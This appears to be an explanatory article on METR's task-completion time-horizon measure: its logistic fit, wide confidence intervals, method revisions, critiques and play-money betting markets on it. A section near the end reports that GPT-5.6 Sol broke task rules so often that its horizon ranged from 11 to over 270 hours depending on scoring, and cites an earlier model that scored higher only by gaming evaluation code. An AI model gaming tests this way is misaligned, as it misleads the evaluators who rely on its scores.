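The fitting procedure chooses the values of *h* and *k* that make the observed passes and failures most probable. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives 1/2, so *h* is the 50% horizon. The steepness of the curve is *k*, and each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by 2^*k*. The curve is logistic in the logarithm of human time, so going from one minute to two multiplies the odds by the same factor as going from five hours to ten.

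Some tasks are variations on one another, and METR groups them into about 80 families. A task in a family of *n* gets a weight of 1/√*n*, so a family of sixteen tasks counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

To estimate how much the horizon depends on the choice of tasks, METR uses bootstrapping. It draws task families at random from the suite, allowing repeats, then draws tasks within those families and attempts at those tasks, and fits the curve again. METR does this many times and publishes the range containing the middle 95% of the resulting horizons as the confidence interval.

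### Claude Opus 4.5 as a worked example

In late 2025, METR tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on the original suite of about 170 tasks. *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, in The Decoder, gives a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes (289 minutes) and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. Those two figures determine the whole fitted curve of success rate against task length.

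At 80% success, the odds of failure, (*t*/*h*)^*k*, are 1/4. With *t* = 27 minutes and *h* = 289 minutes, *k* is ln 4/ln(289/27), or about 0.58, so the odds of failure rise by a factor of 1.5 with each doubling of task length. For a two-hour task, the odds of failure are (120/289)^0.58, or about 0.6, and the predicted success rate is 1/1.6, or 63%.

| Human time | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|
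| 1 minute | 96% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours | 63% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 10 hours | 40% |
| 20 hours | 30% |

The curve is very flat. A model with a 50% horizon of nearly five hours fails more than a third of two-hour tasks and completes almost a third of twenty-hour ones. If *k* were 1, a model with the same 50% horizon would have an 80% horizon of 72 minutes instead of 27.

### What makes the horizon attractive for a bet

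Two people who want to bet on AI progress need a measure that will still work in a year or two, but most benchmarks saturate quickly. Rein explains that researchers who wanted to compare AI in 2017 with AI in 2025 had to judge by eye how much harder the new tests were than the old ones. METR wanted a single measure that it could plot over the whole period.

The series goes back to GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Lee lists some of the later values: about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Ana and Ben can each draw a line through these points to predict the task horizon in any month.

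The developers also don't run the test themselves. Unlike a percentage score, which can't exceed 100, *h* has no upper limit in the formula, and METR can in principle keep adding longer tasks.

However, METR decides which models to test. It warns on its tracker page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that its capacity is limited and that it may publish measurements some time after a model's release or skip a release.

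### Few long tasks and very wide intervals

METR gave Opus 4.5 a 95% interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Thomas Kwa, who wrote the January note and was one of the original paper's main authors, said he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5. The interval for Opus 4.6 was 5 to 66 hours. Lee quotes Rein on that result: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

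To find a model's horizon, METR needs tasks the model fails as well as tasks it passes. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left little evidence of where its ability ends. No task is longer than 30 hours, and the human times for the long ones are mostly guesses. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) counts 31 tasks of eight hours or more in Time Horizon 1.1, only five of which have a measured human time.

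The interval from 5 to 66 hours covers 3.7 doublings, or about 15 months of progress if the horizon doubles every four months. Suppose a model would have an 8-hour horizon on the full range of tasks that METR's suite is meant to represent, and Ana has bet that METR will report at least 10 hours. If the 95% interval runs from half the estimate to twice the estimate, Ana would win about 26% of the time because of which tasks happened to be in the suite. If it runs from a quarter of the estimate to four times the estimate, that rises to 38%. Retesting the model would not reveal the error, because the tasks would be the same.

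Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise, since a task suite that overstates one model's horizon probably overstates the next model's too. Even so, Kwa thinks it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. The outcome of a bet on which of two similar models will have the longer horizon therefore depends largely on the choice of tasks.

The long-run trend is much less sensitive to these errors. Between GPT-4 (4 minutes) and Opus 4.6 (12 hours), the horizon doubled 7.5 times in 35 months, or once every 4.7 months. The doubling time would be 5.6 months if the true figure for Opus 4.6 was 5 hours, and 3.5 months if it was 66 hours. This range leaves out the error in GPT-4's figure, but it shows why METR is more confident in the slope of its chart than in any single point. Kwa considered the slope one of the original paper's most important results,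 along with its implication that the horizon would reach one month (167 working hours) in about 2030.

Over a shorter bet, the horizon grows less relative to the measurement error. Suppose Ana expects the horizon to double every four months and Ben expects it to double every seven. If a reading could be wrong by a factor of two, it would take about 19 months before a reading could distinguish their forecasts. With an interval as wide as the one for Opus 4.6, it would take about 35 months. Starting from 12 hours, Ana would by then expect a horizon of almost 5,000 hours, far beyond anything in Time Horizon 1.1.

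### Two revisions in three months

METR changed its task suite in January 2026 and its fitting procedure in March, so anyone who bet on the task horizon in late 2025 saw the measure change twice.

Time Horizon 1.1 added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, which took the total from 170 to 228. METR also moved its tests to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. METR (2026) re-estimated 14 of the 33 models that had horizons under the old version, and most of the new values fell within the old intervals. It left out the other 19 because they were no longer available, needed substantial changes to their tools or had been too far behind the frontier to affect the trend. Comparing those 19 with later models therefore means comparing results from two versions of the test.

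The revision changed the apparent speed of progress more than most individual values. METR's earlier headline figure was a doubling every seven months, or 3.3-fold growth a year. After the update, the forum post *METR Time Horizons* put current growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. Part of the difference comes from the period, since the post contrasts the current rate with roughly threefold growth before 2024. But if Ana and Ben had bet in December on whether METR's estimated doubling time would fall below five months, the new suite could have helped settle the bet even if no new model had been released.

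The March change corrected a mistake in METR's fitting procedure. The procedure had penalized steep curves, a common statistical technique called regularization, which made every curve slightly too flat. For a strong model, most of the evidence comes from tasks shorter than its horizon. A flatter curve through those results falls to 50% at a longer task length, so the model's estimated horizon was too long.

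A small change in the curve's steepness can noticeably shift the 50% horizon. If a curve passes through 80% at one hour, it reaches 50% at about 10 hours with *k* = 0.60 and at 8.4 hours with *k* = 0.65. METR (2026), in a March note by Alexander Barry on its modelling assumptions, reports that the correction reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Earlier models' horizons changed less. The outcome of a bet with a 9-hour threshold could have depended on whether its terms referred to the figure first published for a model or the figure on METR's page at the deadline.

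### Other reasonable ways to calculate the same horizon

Having found one mistake, Barry looked for other choices that affect the results. He concentrated on Opus 4.6, which was then the model closest to the end of the suite:

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Leave out the public tasks | Opus 4.6 falls from 11 h 59 min to 7 h 11 min |
| Treat every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success | Opus 4.6 falls from 12 hours to 9 |
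| Fit a different reasonable curve | Recent models fall by up to 35% |
| Cap human times at 8 hours | Recent models fall by 10–15% |
| Correct for errors in human times | Leading models fall by perhaps 30%, with 0–60% possible |

Only 34 of the 228 tasks are public, so the size of their effect is striking. People can read these tasks online, and they include all five from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. Opus 4.5 failed every attempt at one of the five, while Opus 4.6 succeeded every time. On three others, success rates rose from 25–50% to 86–100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Barry thought the scores looked legitimate because the model was also good at similar problems elsewhere. He attributed the effect to how much a handful of tasks can change a horizon. For most other models, leaving out the public tasks changed the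 50% horizon by only 5–10%.

Failures on very easy tasks can raise a model's measured 50% horizon. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed at such tasks, and METR's curve can fit those failures only by becoming flatter, which moves the 50% point to longer tasks. If Opus 4.6 had succeeded at all the easy tasks, its 50% horizon would have been a quarter shorter, while its 80% horizon would have nearly doubled to more than two hours. Someone who bet on a high 50% horizon could therefore lose because the model had improved on easy tasks.

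Errors in the human times also matter most for the longest tasks. Barry calculated that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. For tasks that people were timed on, averaging four attempts reduces the factor to about 1.6. The largest of a set of noisy figures are usually too high, so many tasks listed at 15 or 20 hours are probably shorter.

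All five changes reduce the 50% horizon of a leading model. Barry emphasises that the results generally stay within METR's published intervals and that the choice of tasks remains the biggest source of uncertainty. Even so, a change in METR's method would probably help whoever bet on slower progress, because the most likely improvements would lower recent figures.

### Fourteen tasks in the decisive range

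When METR published the result for Opus 4.5, Shashwat Goel responded with *How to game the METR plot*. During 2025, the horizons of leading models had grown from about one hour to about four, and Goel found that only 14 tasks in the original suite fell in that range. He thought people were basing investment decisions and research priorities on far too little data.

Goel's example was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose published horizon was 59 minutes. It completed about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, which seems to imply a longer horizon. But it failed all the tasks lasting two to four hours, of which there were only six, and those failures lowered the curve. Most of the six were cybersecurity contests, and he suspected that Anthropic had been cautious about training its model for hacking.

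The topics were public too. Most tasks longer than a minute come from HCAST, a METR benchmark whose paper describes every task. Many tasks in the decisive range were cybersecurity contests and machine-learning exercises, so a company could buy training data on those subjects. Goel pointed out that companies already had commercial reasons to train for this kind of work, and that the chart therefore measures what they are trying hardest to improve. He did not accuse any company of buying such data to raise its horizon.

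Rein accepts much of this. METR concentrates on software partly because it worries most about AI that can do research or hacking, and partly because a program can check the answers. He agrees that testing mostly software probably makes models look more capable than they are in other fields, but he expects developers could apply the same training methods there once they had a reason to.

In a reply to Goel's post, one reader made a rough check of how much the small sample mattered by comparing Opus 4.5's success rates in each range of task lengths with the earlier trend. The reader judged the model to be one or two months ahead of the trend, compared with four and a half months according to the published horizon, and attributed much of the difference to the curve fitting. Time Horizon 1.1 has more long tasks, which helps with this problem. Barry's comparison of public and private tasks could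 reveal whether a model had memorised particular solutions, but not whether its developer had trained it heavily on the published topics.

### Whether the method produces the exponential trend

Goel also suspected that the steady doubling came almost automatically from the choice of a logistic curve. He reproduced the trend using only each model's overall score and a fixed steepness for the curve, without using data on which tasks the model had passed.

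A METR employee, speaking personally, replaced the logistic curve with a deliberately crude alternative and still got exponential growth. Another commenter used a method that assumes no particular curve and found a similar trend with wider intervals. The METR employee attributed the exponential growth to task lengths being spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale and models' scores rising at a roughly steady rate.

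The arithmetic supports that explanation. Going from one second to 20 hours takes about 16 doublings. If tasks are spread evenly across those doublings, each doubling of the horizon adds about 1/16, or six percentage points, to a model's score. One commenter gave overall scores of 66% for o3, 70% for GPT-5 and 75% for Opus 4.5. METR's method turned the five-point difference between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 into roughly a doubling of the horizon. The commenter doubted that a programmer who scored 75% would be three times as good as one who scored 65%, and noted that progress would have looked slow on a chart of the raw scores.

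Goel partly accepted the replies and came to think that the shape of the curve didn't matter much. The exponential trend is a real finding in the sense that scores could have stopped rising, or long tasks could have been no harder for models than short ones. The trend's size in hours comes from the human timings. A bet that the horizon will double is, in effect, a bet that the score will rise by five or six points, or about ten tasks out of 170.

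### Unrealistic tasks and a narrow pool of testers

Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph*, published in Transformer, that the benchmark shows almost nothing about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. He relies partly on METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real ones. A program scores every task, so the answers must be in a form it can check. No task involves cooperating or competing with anyone else, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few have severe consequences for a mistake.

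METR concedes these points, and the January note adds more. METR applied the method to other fields and found similar horizons in mathematics and software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight. Kwa put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate, although expensive jobs should take longer. Kwa still doesn't know why. Naam's comparison with records of work inside OpenAI and Google supports the same concerns.

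Witkin also charges that METR based its human times on an "exceedingly small, biased sample of their peers". METR describes its testers as skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Rein explains that timing random people would not be very informative, since they would never do such work. Kwa acknowledges that the best engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster, and that different conventions for human times could change horizons by a factor of more than 1.25.

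A biased pool of testers matters less for a bet on growth than for a claim about what models can do. If METR's testers took twice as long as a typical engineer at an AI company, a 12-hour horizon would be 6 hours of that engineer's time. Earlier horizons would also halve, so the doubling time would stay the same.

The bias distorts the trend only if it varies with task length. Kwa credits this concern to his colleague Tom Cunningham, and it arises because METR has so few measured times for long tasks. Suppose a reported horizon rises from 1 hour to 12 in a year, a doubling every 3.3 months. If METR estimated the length of short tasks correctly but overestimated long ones by a factor of two, the real rise would be from 1 hour to 6, a doubling every 4.6 months. An error like this could make progress appear to accelerate, and bettors are often arguing about whether it is accelerating.

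Daniel Filan, who interviewed Rein for AXRP, raised a different problem with measuring tasks by human time. Multiplying two-digit numbers by hand and solving a simple differential equation each take a couple of minutes for someone who knows how, but most people would call the equation harder. Rein answered that METR wants to leave expertise out of the measure. Models already answer questions that very few people can, but still fail at ordinary jobs with many steps. He hopes time captures something closer to the number of steps, though he called this speculative.

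### The 50% bar

In May 2026, METR's chart showed a horizon of about sixteen hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and the forecaster Peter Wildeford worried that the model had "broken" the graph. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, replied that the model had broken it only at an arbitrary success rate of 50%. He argued that there was plenty of room left at 80% and more at 95%, and that a measure based on succeeding half the time has nothing to do with reliability, the main weakness of generative AI.

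Marcus is right that the 50% horizon is a poor guide to which jobs people can hand over to AI. METR made the same point in its January note, adding that some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. The 50% and 80% horizons can also give different impressions of the same model. Opus 4.5 set a record at 50%, but its 80% horizon, 27 minutes, was about the same as that of older models.

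However, METR calculates the 50% and 80% horizons from the same two-parameter curve, so a model that improves only on very long tasks can get a lower 80% horizon. Barry found that other reasonable curves would raise recent models' 80% horizons by up to 100%. The 80% horizon can rise further before it exceeds what the benchmark can measure, but a bet on it depends more on the shape of the curve.

METR can't yet reliably measure horizons at higher success rates. The formula would give Opus 4.5 a 95% horizon of about two minutes and a 99% horizon of seven seconds, but METR's curve fits the data badly at such high success rates, so these numbers mean very little. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of task lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect model would score 98%, and its 99%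 horizon would be zero.

### Why some doublings are easier than others

METR fits its curve on the assumption that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian and Nguyen tested this assumption in October 2026 with METR's data on 26 AI systems. In their models, difficulty could rise at different rates for tasks of different lengths, and in one version each task also had a difficulty of its own. They fitted the models to four-fifths of the task families, predicted the results on the rest, and repeated this until they had predicted the results for every family.

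On all twelve measures of accuracy, their average predictions were better than the baseline's, a slightly better version of METR's method. The main difference was the nearly flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

The correction mostly affects six systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates fall outside METR's original 95% intervals. For the strongest systems, the different methods produce almost the same estimates. The flat stretch matters little for bets on current models, but it does matter to anyone using the GPT-4 era to work out how much ability a doubling represents.

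Fithian and Nguyen also estimated each system's general ability on the tasks, without converting it to human time. Once rescaled to fit METR's chart, their estimates were almost identical to METR's (R² = 0.996, where 1 would be a perfect match). METR's published horizon therefore seems to be a very good measure of ability on its own suite, even where the figure in minutes is wrong. That makes it better suited to bets on which models are improving, and how steadily, than to bets that take the hours literally.

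Repeated attempts at the same task add less information than independent ones would. In METR's data, 83% of the sets of attempts a model makes at a task are all passes or all failures, compared with about 60% if the attempts were independent. Running a model eight more times on the same tasks is therefore a poor substitute for writing more tasks.

Nobody knows whether difficulty will keep rising with task length at the same rate beyond the current tasks. Fithian and Nguyen see no reason why it must, and suggest it could rise unusually slowly or quickly over some ranges of longer tasks. If tasks between 30 and 300 hours were as similar in difficulty as those between 2 and 30 minutes, the measured horizon could rise quickly from 30 to 300 hours, and Ana would win her bet on fast doubling without the burst of progress she had predicted.

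### METR's update of November 2026

On 20 November 2026, METR published new results for publicly available models, whose capabilities the title describes as "getting harder to measure". Kinniment and colleagues focused on abilities that could speed up AI research. They still rated tasks by how long humans need, but added checks on the robustness of the results and on the horizon estimates.

Newsroom America, summarising a report in *MIT Technology Review*, describes two additions to the suite. One is a set of tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than any in the original. These address the shortage of tasks hard enough for the best models to fail. The other is a set of more open-ended tasks, some of which depend on judgment.

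The models continued to improve exponentially on tasks with answers that a program can check. They showed weaker judgment when they tried to design evaluations and score philosophical arguments. Newsroom America connects the difference to reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for successful attempts. The method works well in programming and mathematics, where success is easy to check, but is harder to apply to tasks like choosing a research direction, where success is vague or takes a long time to confirm. Sayash Kapoor, who has long criticised AI benchmarks, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended work.

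METR can evidently still produce a horizon chart, but each extension makes the chart more expensive or less certain. Timing four people on a single task that takes a working month would require 668 hours of skilled labour, or about $67,000 at $100 an hour. Estimating the time is cheaper, but if the new estimates are no better than the old ones, one in five will be wrong by more than a factor of four. Open-ended tasks avoid the bias towards work that a program can mark, but they require human graders, and other experts might have judged the models' evaluations more generously than METR's staff did.

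A bet on the horizon made before November also needs to specify which task suite counts. Time Horizon 1.1 put almost no upper limit on the estimated horizon of a model that passed nearly all its tasks. The longer tasks could give the same model a much lower figure or confirm a higher one.

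## What happened to bets and forecasts on METR's task horizon

People have bet on METR's task horizon since spring 2025, mostly on Manifold, which uses play money. Others have published forecasts without betting on them. There seem to be no recorded real-money bets on it between named people, like the one between Caplan and Barnett on economics exams. Traders in the play-money markets argued about the rules in public, though, so their arguments still show which terms cause disputes.

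### Play-money markets on how fast the horizon doubles

Manifold's *Will METR's "50%-task-completion time horizon" SotA double in under 7 months?* had unusually careful terms ("SotA" means state of the art, the best result so far). The start date was 24 February 2025 and the deadline was 24 September. A model counted from the day the public could use it, even if METR reported on it later. The target was originally twice the 59-minute horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A trader objected that this model was well above the trend, so the creator used the trend's value of 40 minutes instead, which lowered the target from about 118 minutes to 80.

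tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, gives METR's figures for the models that followed: 92 minutes for o3, 110 for Grok 4 and 137 for GPT-5. OpenAI released o3 in April, so it met the revised target within two months. Neither o3 nor Grok 4 would have met the original one, and traders would have had to wait for GPT-5 in August. Both versions lead to "yes", but with a June deadline they would have led to opposite results.

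Only seven traders took part in Manifold's *Sudden jump in AI long-horizon capabilities (1-4 hr version)*. They bet on whether AI would take less than a year to go from completing most 15-to-60-minute tasks to completing most 1-to-4-hour tasks. The market resolved "yes".

The worst confusion was over whether growth would slow. Manifold's *Will the METR long-horizons have a >6 month doubling time* required a slow period of at least four months before 2026. Its creator had not said whether the 50% or the 80% horizon counted, or how to calculate the doubling time. One trader compared o3 with GPT-5, found a doubling time of 6.5 months and assumed the answer was already "yes". Another compared each new model with the record up to six months before its release. GPT-5 had more than doubled Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon, so on this method growth had not slowed.

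While these questions were unanswered, Manifold showed a 79% chance of "yes". On 30 November 2025 the creator chose the 50% horizon and the six-month comparison. The market would resolve "yes" only if four consecutive months passed without a new model doubling the record from six months earlier. The price fell to 18% afterwards, though news about models may be part of the reason.

Under the clarified rule, the answer was "no". Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November, less than four months after GPT-5, and its 289-minute horizon was three times the record from six months earlier. But no model released between April and November had doubled o3's horizon, so a trader who measured the slowdown from o3 could have called the same seven months a clear "yes".

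Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* runs until 31 December 2026 and has more detailed terms. The judge, forecaster Eli Lifland, can adjust or disqualify contaminated scores. The terms allow a successor to METR's task suite if its tasks are about as hard at each length, and a model counts only if it costs no more than paying a human to do the same work. The doubling time is calculated from a line of best fit through the logarithms of every record time horizon set in the twelve months before the latest record. In March 2026, traders split 70% of the probability almost evenly among four ranges: under 3 months, 3–3.5, 3.5–4 and 4–4.5.

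Using the best fit makes the result depend less on one noisy reading, but traders struggled to predict the result. One calculated that a three-month doubling time would require a horizon of 43 hours by late November, then corrected this to 85 hours. Another divided 19 hours by Opus 4.5's 4 hours 49 minutes, took the base-2 logarithm and got 1.98. The trader asked whether this meant a doubling time of one month. It meant two doublings a year, or one about every six months.

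A forecaster who correctly calculates the doubling time from the first and last values can still pick the wrong range. Suppose new records arrive every three months and rise from 5 hours to 20 over a year. If they rise by the same percentage each time, the best-fit doubling time is 6 months. If they go from 5 hours to 16, 17, 18 and then 20, it is 7.2 months. These two results fall in different ranges of the market.

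### Play-money markets on the longest horizon

A market on the longest horizon depends on a single number, so it can be settled without agreeing on a growth rate. Manifold's *Best AI time horizon by February 2026, per METR?* covered models released by 28 February and used METR's figures as of 30 April. Earlier, traders gave 6 to 8 hours a 57% chance and 8 to 16 hours a 13% chance. METR then measured Claude Opus 4.6 at 14.5 hours, and the probability of the 8-to-16 range rose to 92%.

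METR corrected its fitting procedure in March, which reduced the 14.5-hour figure to 11 hours 59 minutes. Both figures fall between 8 and 16 hours, so the correction didn't affect this market. It could easily have affected Manifold's *Best METR 50% Time Horizon in 2026*, which has separate contracts for eighteen thresholds and lets the creator settle each one as soon as a model passes it. The original figure was above the 12-hour and 14-hour thresholds, but the corrected figure was a minute below the 12-hour one.

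On 1 February, before the Opus 4.6 result, this market put the chance of a horizon over 16 hours at 71% and over 32 hours at 23%. In late 2025 Nikola Jurkovic, who works at METR, asked colleagues what the longest 50% horizon would be by the end of 2026, and traders copied the answers onto several Manifold pages. On average, the staff put the chance of more than 16 hours at 68% (twelve people answered) and more than 32 hours at 29% (ten people). About half of the respondents were technical researchers.

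The staff gave these probabilities on the condition that METR would report a figure comparable to its existing measure, and they put the chance of that at only about 60%. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) attributes the difficulty to the tasks behind the original horizon, most of which took people eight hours or less. Multiplying the averages gives a rough 41% chance that METR would report a comparable figure above 16 hours, and 17% for one above 32. The market had no rule for a missing figure, so its traders could not tell whether their 71% was close to the staff's conditional 68% or far above the 41%.

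Manifold's *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?* did have such a rule. It covered models released by 31 August and closed on 31 October to give METR two more months for testing. It would resolve on METR's "headline" figure, even if METR added harder tasks. The market might resolve N/A, which cancels it, if METR stopped publishing a headline figure and its new tests were too different from those of mid-2025 to compare.

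In September 2025, Manifold showed a 30% chance of a task horizon of 16 hours or more. The chance was down to 15% by December and was 21% in February 2026, two days after the release of Opus 4.6.

| Longest 50% horizon | September 2025 | December 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 6 hours | 18% | 15% | 4% |
| 6 to 8 hours | 12% | 27% | 8% |
| 8 to 12 hours | 22% | 27% | 32% |
| 12 to 16 hours | 17% | 16% | 36% |
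| 16 to 24 hours | 19% | 11% | 16% |
| 24 hours or more | 11% | 4% | 5% |

The market's creator had also converted hours into doubling times. Reaching 16 hours by the end of August from GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes would require a doubling every 4.5 months. Time Horizon 1.1 then raised GPT-5's figure to about 3 hours, which meant that reaching 16 hours would require a doubling only every 5.3 months. Someone who had bought "16 to 24 hours" as a bet on fast growth could now win with slower growth.

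METR may also never test a particular model. Manifold's market *Claude Sonnet 4.6 METR 50% time horizon* allowed version 4.7 to be used instead if METR skipped 4.6. In early May, three weeks before the market was due to close, traders were still waiting for a figure.

Two markets used the 80% horizon. Manifold's *[ACX 2026] Will an AI model reach a 3 hour time horizon* follows a Metaculus question on whether METR will estimate an 80% horizon of at least three hours during 2026. The Manifold market stood at 86% in April, although one trader expected it to resolve N/A because the 50% measure was about to break down. It stays open until the end of the year.

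In Manifold's market *Ratio of Claude Mythos METR 50% to 80% time horizon*, traders put 97% on a ratio between 5 and 7.5. The ratio for Opus 4.6 is about 10, from horizons of 11 hours 59 minutes at 50% and 1 hour 10 minutes at 80%. METR reported Mythos's 50% horizon only as "at least 16 hours", so a ratio calculated from that figure is also a minimum. If the true horizon is 32 hours, the true ratio is twice what the traders calculated using 16 hours.

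### Published forecasts

In mid-2025, some forecasters had thought much faster growth was possible. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalls finding the case for very fast progress that year reasonably compelling. Such progress might have meant an 8-hour horizon by August, but GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes. Opus 4.6 passed eight hours six months later. Greenblatt put the doubling time at around 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 over the longer run.

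A commenter on tdo's post doubted that any model in 2025 would have eight times GPT-5's 80% horizon, which was 25 minutes. The fastest curve in *AI 2027* reached four hours by the end of that year. The commenter was right. At the end of the year, Opus 4.5's 80% horizon was 27 minutes, and its 50% horizon was only about twice GPT-5's.

*AI 2027*'s lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, came closer to a bet. In spring 2025 he asked a sceptic to name disagreements that would resolve before 2027. He suggested checking whether the best version of METR's benchmark showed a plateau or at least a fourfold improvement a year later. The sceptic expected a plateau, and was more confident that the horizon would not grow sixteenfold in two years. Neither named a stake.

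Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was 59 minutes, so a fourfold rise meant 3 hours 56 minutes, which Opus 4.5 passed in November. By the following spring, Opus 4.6's horizon was twelve times the starting figure. A sixteenfold rise meant 15 hours 44 minutes, and even the lower bound for Claude Mythos Preview was just high enough, after about one year instead of two. METR's old trend implied only 3.3-fold growth in a year, so Kokotajlo had bet on faster growth than the trend and still won easily.

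The sceptic had said that a continuing trend would be very worrying, so the result should have changed that person's mind. Another participant told Kokotajlo that their disagreement did not depend on the horizon. This person expected models to beat METR's eight-hour tasks within 21 months and still be unable to do a day's work as a software engineer. Naam's comparison with records of real work supports that view, and a bet on the horizon would not have tested it.

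Ajeya Cotra's forecast became outdated much sooner. On 14 January 2026, her median for the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but she went higher in case growth had sped up. She withdrew the forecast on 5 March in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). By then she worked at METR, and she guessed that the true horizon in December would be over 100 hours if anyone could measure it.

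Her reason was that METR had estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. If that figure was right, doubling every seven months would still bring the horizon to 35 hours by the end of the year, and doubling every four months would bring it to 78 hours, so a median of 24 hours looks too low. To reach 100 hours, the horizon would have to double every three and a half months. But if the true figure for Opus 4.6 was 5 hours, the bottom of METR's interval, doubling every seven months would bring the horizon to only about 15 hours.

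Cotra didn't take the 12 hours literally, and she had other evidence for revising her forecast. METR's suite had 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once and four reliably. AI agents had also written a C compiler and ported a large game, which would take people weeks or months. Her revision is reasonable as a judgement about AI, but the January forecast could still prove accurate about the number METR reports, which would settle a bet.

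### GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos Preview

In June 2026, METR (2026) gave three values for the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, because the model had broken the rules of its tasks more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. METR normally counts cheating runs as failures, which gives 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40. Leaving those runs out gives 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400. The interval is so wide because no data remain for several of the most informative long tasks. Counting the cheating runs as successes gives more than 270 hours.

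Going from 11.3 to 270 hours takes 4.6 doublings, so at four months per doubling, the choice of scoring rule alone changes the result by about eighteen months of progress. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the lowest value puts Sol roughly level with Opus 4.6 and behind Mythos, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks.

METR considered none of the three values robust. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models. That makes 270 hours hard to believe, but it isn't enough to determine which range a market should pay.

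The problem may have been foreseeable. Smith reports in *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code* that an earlier OpenAI model had a time horizon of 5.7 or 13 hours, depending on the scoring rule. The article is AI-generated, so it is weak evidence for the exact numbers.

Claude Mythos Preview raised a different problem. METR's tracker page listed it at "at least 16 hours" in May 2026 and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks. All these models came out before the end of August, and depending on the reading they could select any of the top four ranges in the August market:

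| Model and reading | 50% horizon | Range in the August market |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, corrected | 11 h 59 min | 8 to 12 hours |
| Opus 4.6, as first published | 14.5 hours | 12 to 16 hours |
| Sol, cheating runs count as failures | 11.3 hours | 8 to 12 hours |
| Sol, cheating runs left out | 71 hours | 24 hours or more |
| Sol, cheating runs count as successes | Over 270 hours | 24 hours or more |
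| Mythos Preview, bound read as a number | 16 hours | 16 to 24 hours |
| Mythos Preview, bound read as a minimum | 16 hours or more | 16 to 24 hours, or 24 or more |

On the plainest reading of the terms, the answer is 16 to 24 hours, because Mythos Preview has the highest headline figure, "at least 16 hours", and Sol's is 11.3 hours under METR's usual rule. But "at least 16 hours" would also fit a model with a 30-hour horizon, so a trader who had bought "24 hours or more" could fairly complain of losing because METR lacked long tasks. Someone could also argue that a preview isn't a release, and without Mythos Preview the answer would fall to 8 to 12 hours.

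METR kept its chart but ran out of tasks hard enough for the best models. The rule for changed tasks did not help, because it covered the case where METR stopped publishing a headline figure and moved to very different tests. Kinniment and colleagues published results from a longer suite on 20 November, twenty days after the market closed.

The market for the whole of 2026 is even more sensitive to which estimate is used. Sol's lowest value passes three of the market's eighteen thresholds, while 71 hours passes all of them. A horizon of exactly 16 hours falls in the August market's 16-to-24 range but does not satisfy a contract for *more than* 16 hours. METR has until 31 December to publish a figure that settles the matter.

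### Can anyone bet on month-long tasks?

Many people who argue about METR's chart care less about 16-hour tasks than about whether AI will do a month of skilled work. In 2025 a sceptical reader of *AI 2027* was 80% confident that nothing built like today's systems would ever complete month-long software tasks with 80% reliability at a human's cost and speed. The reader would have loved to bet on this, but predicted that there would be no good benchmark of such tasks to settle the bet.

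The argument is that each doubling of task length makes tasks harder to write, time and check. In METR's data on 189 tasks, people had predicted that 11 would take at least eight hours, but only about four did. Only 61% of human attempts succeeded. The reader thought a year of work and a couple of million dollars might produce a barely usable benchmark of 32-hour tasks. The reader also thought a 64-hour benchmark would be impractical and a 128-hour one might be impossible within ten years.

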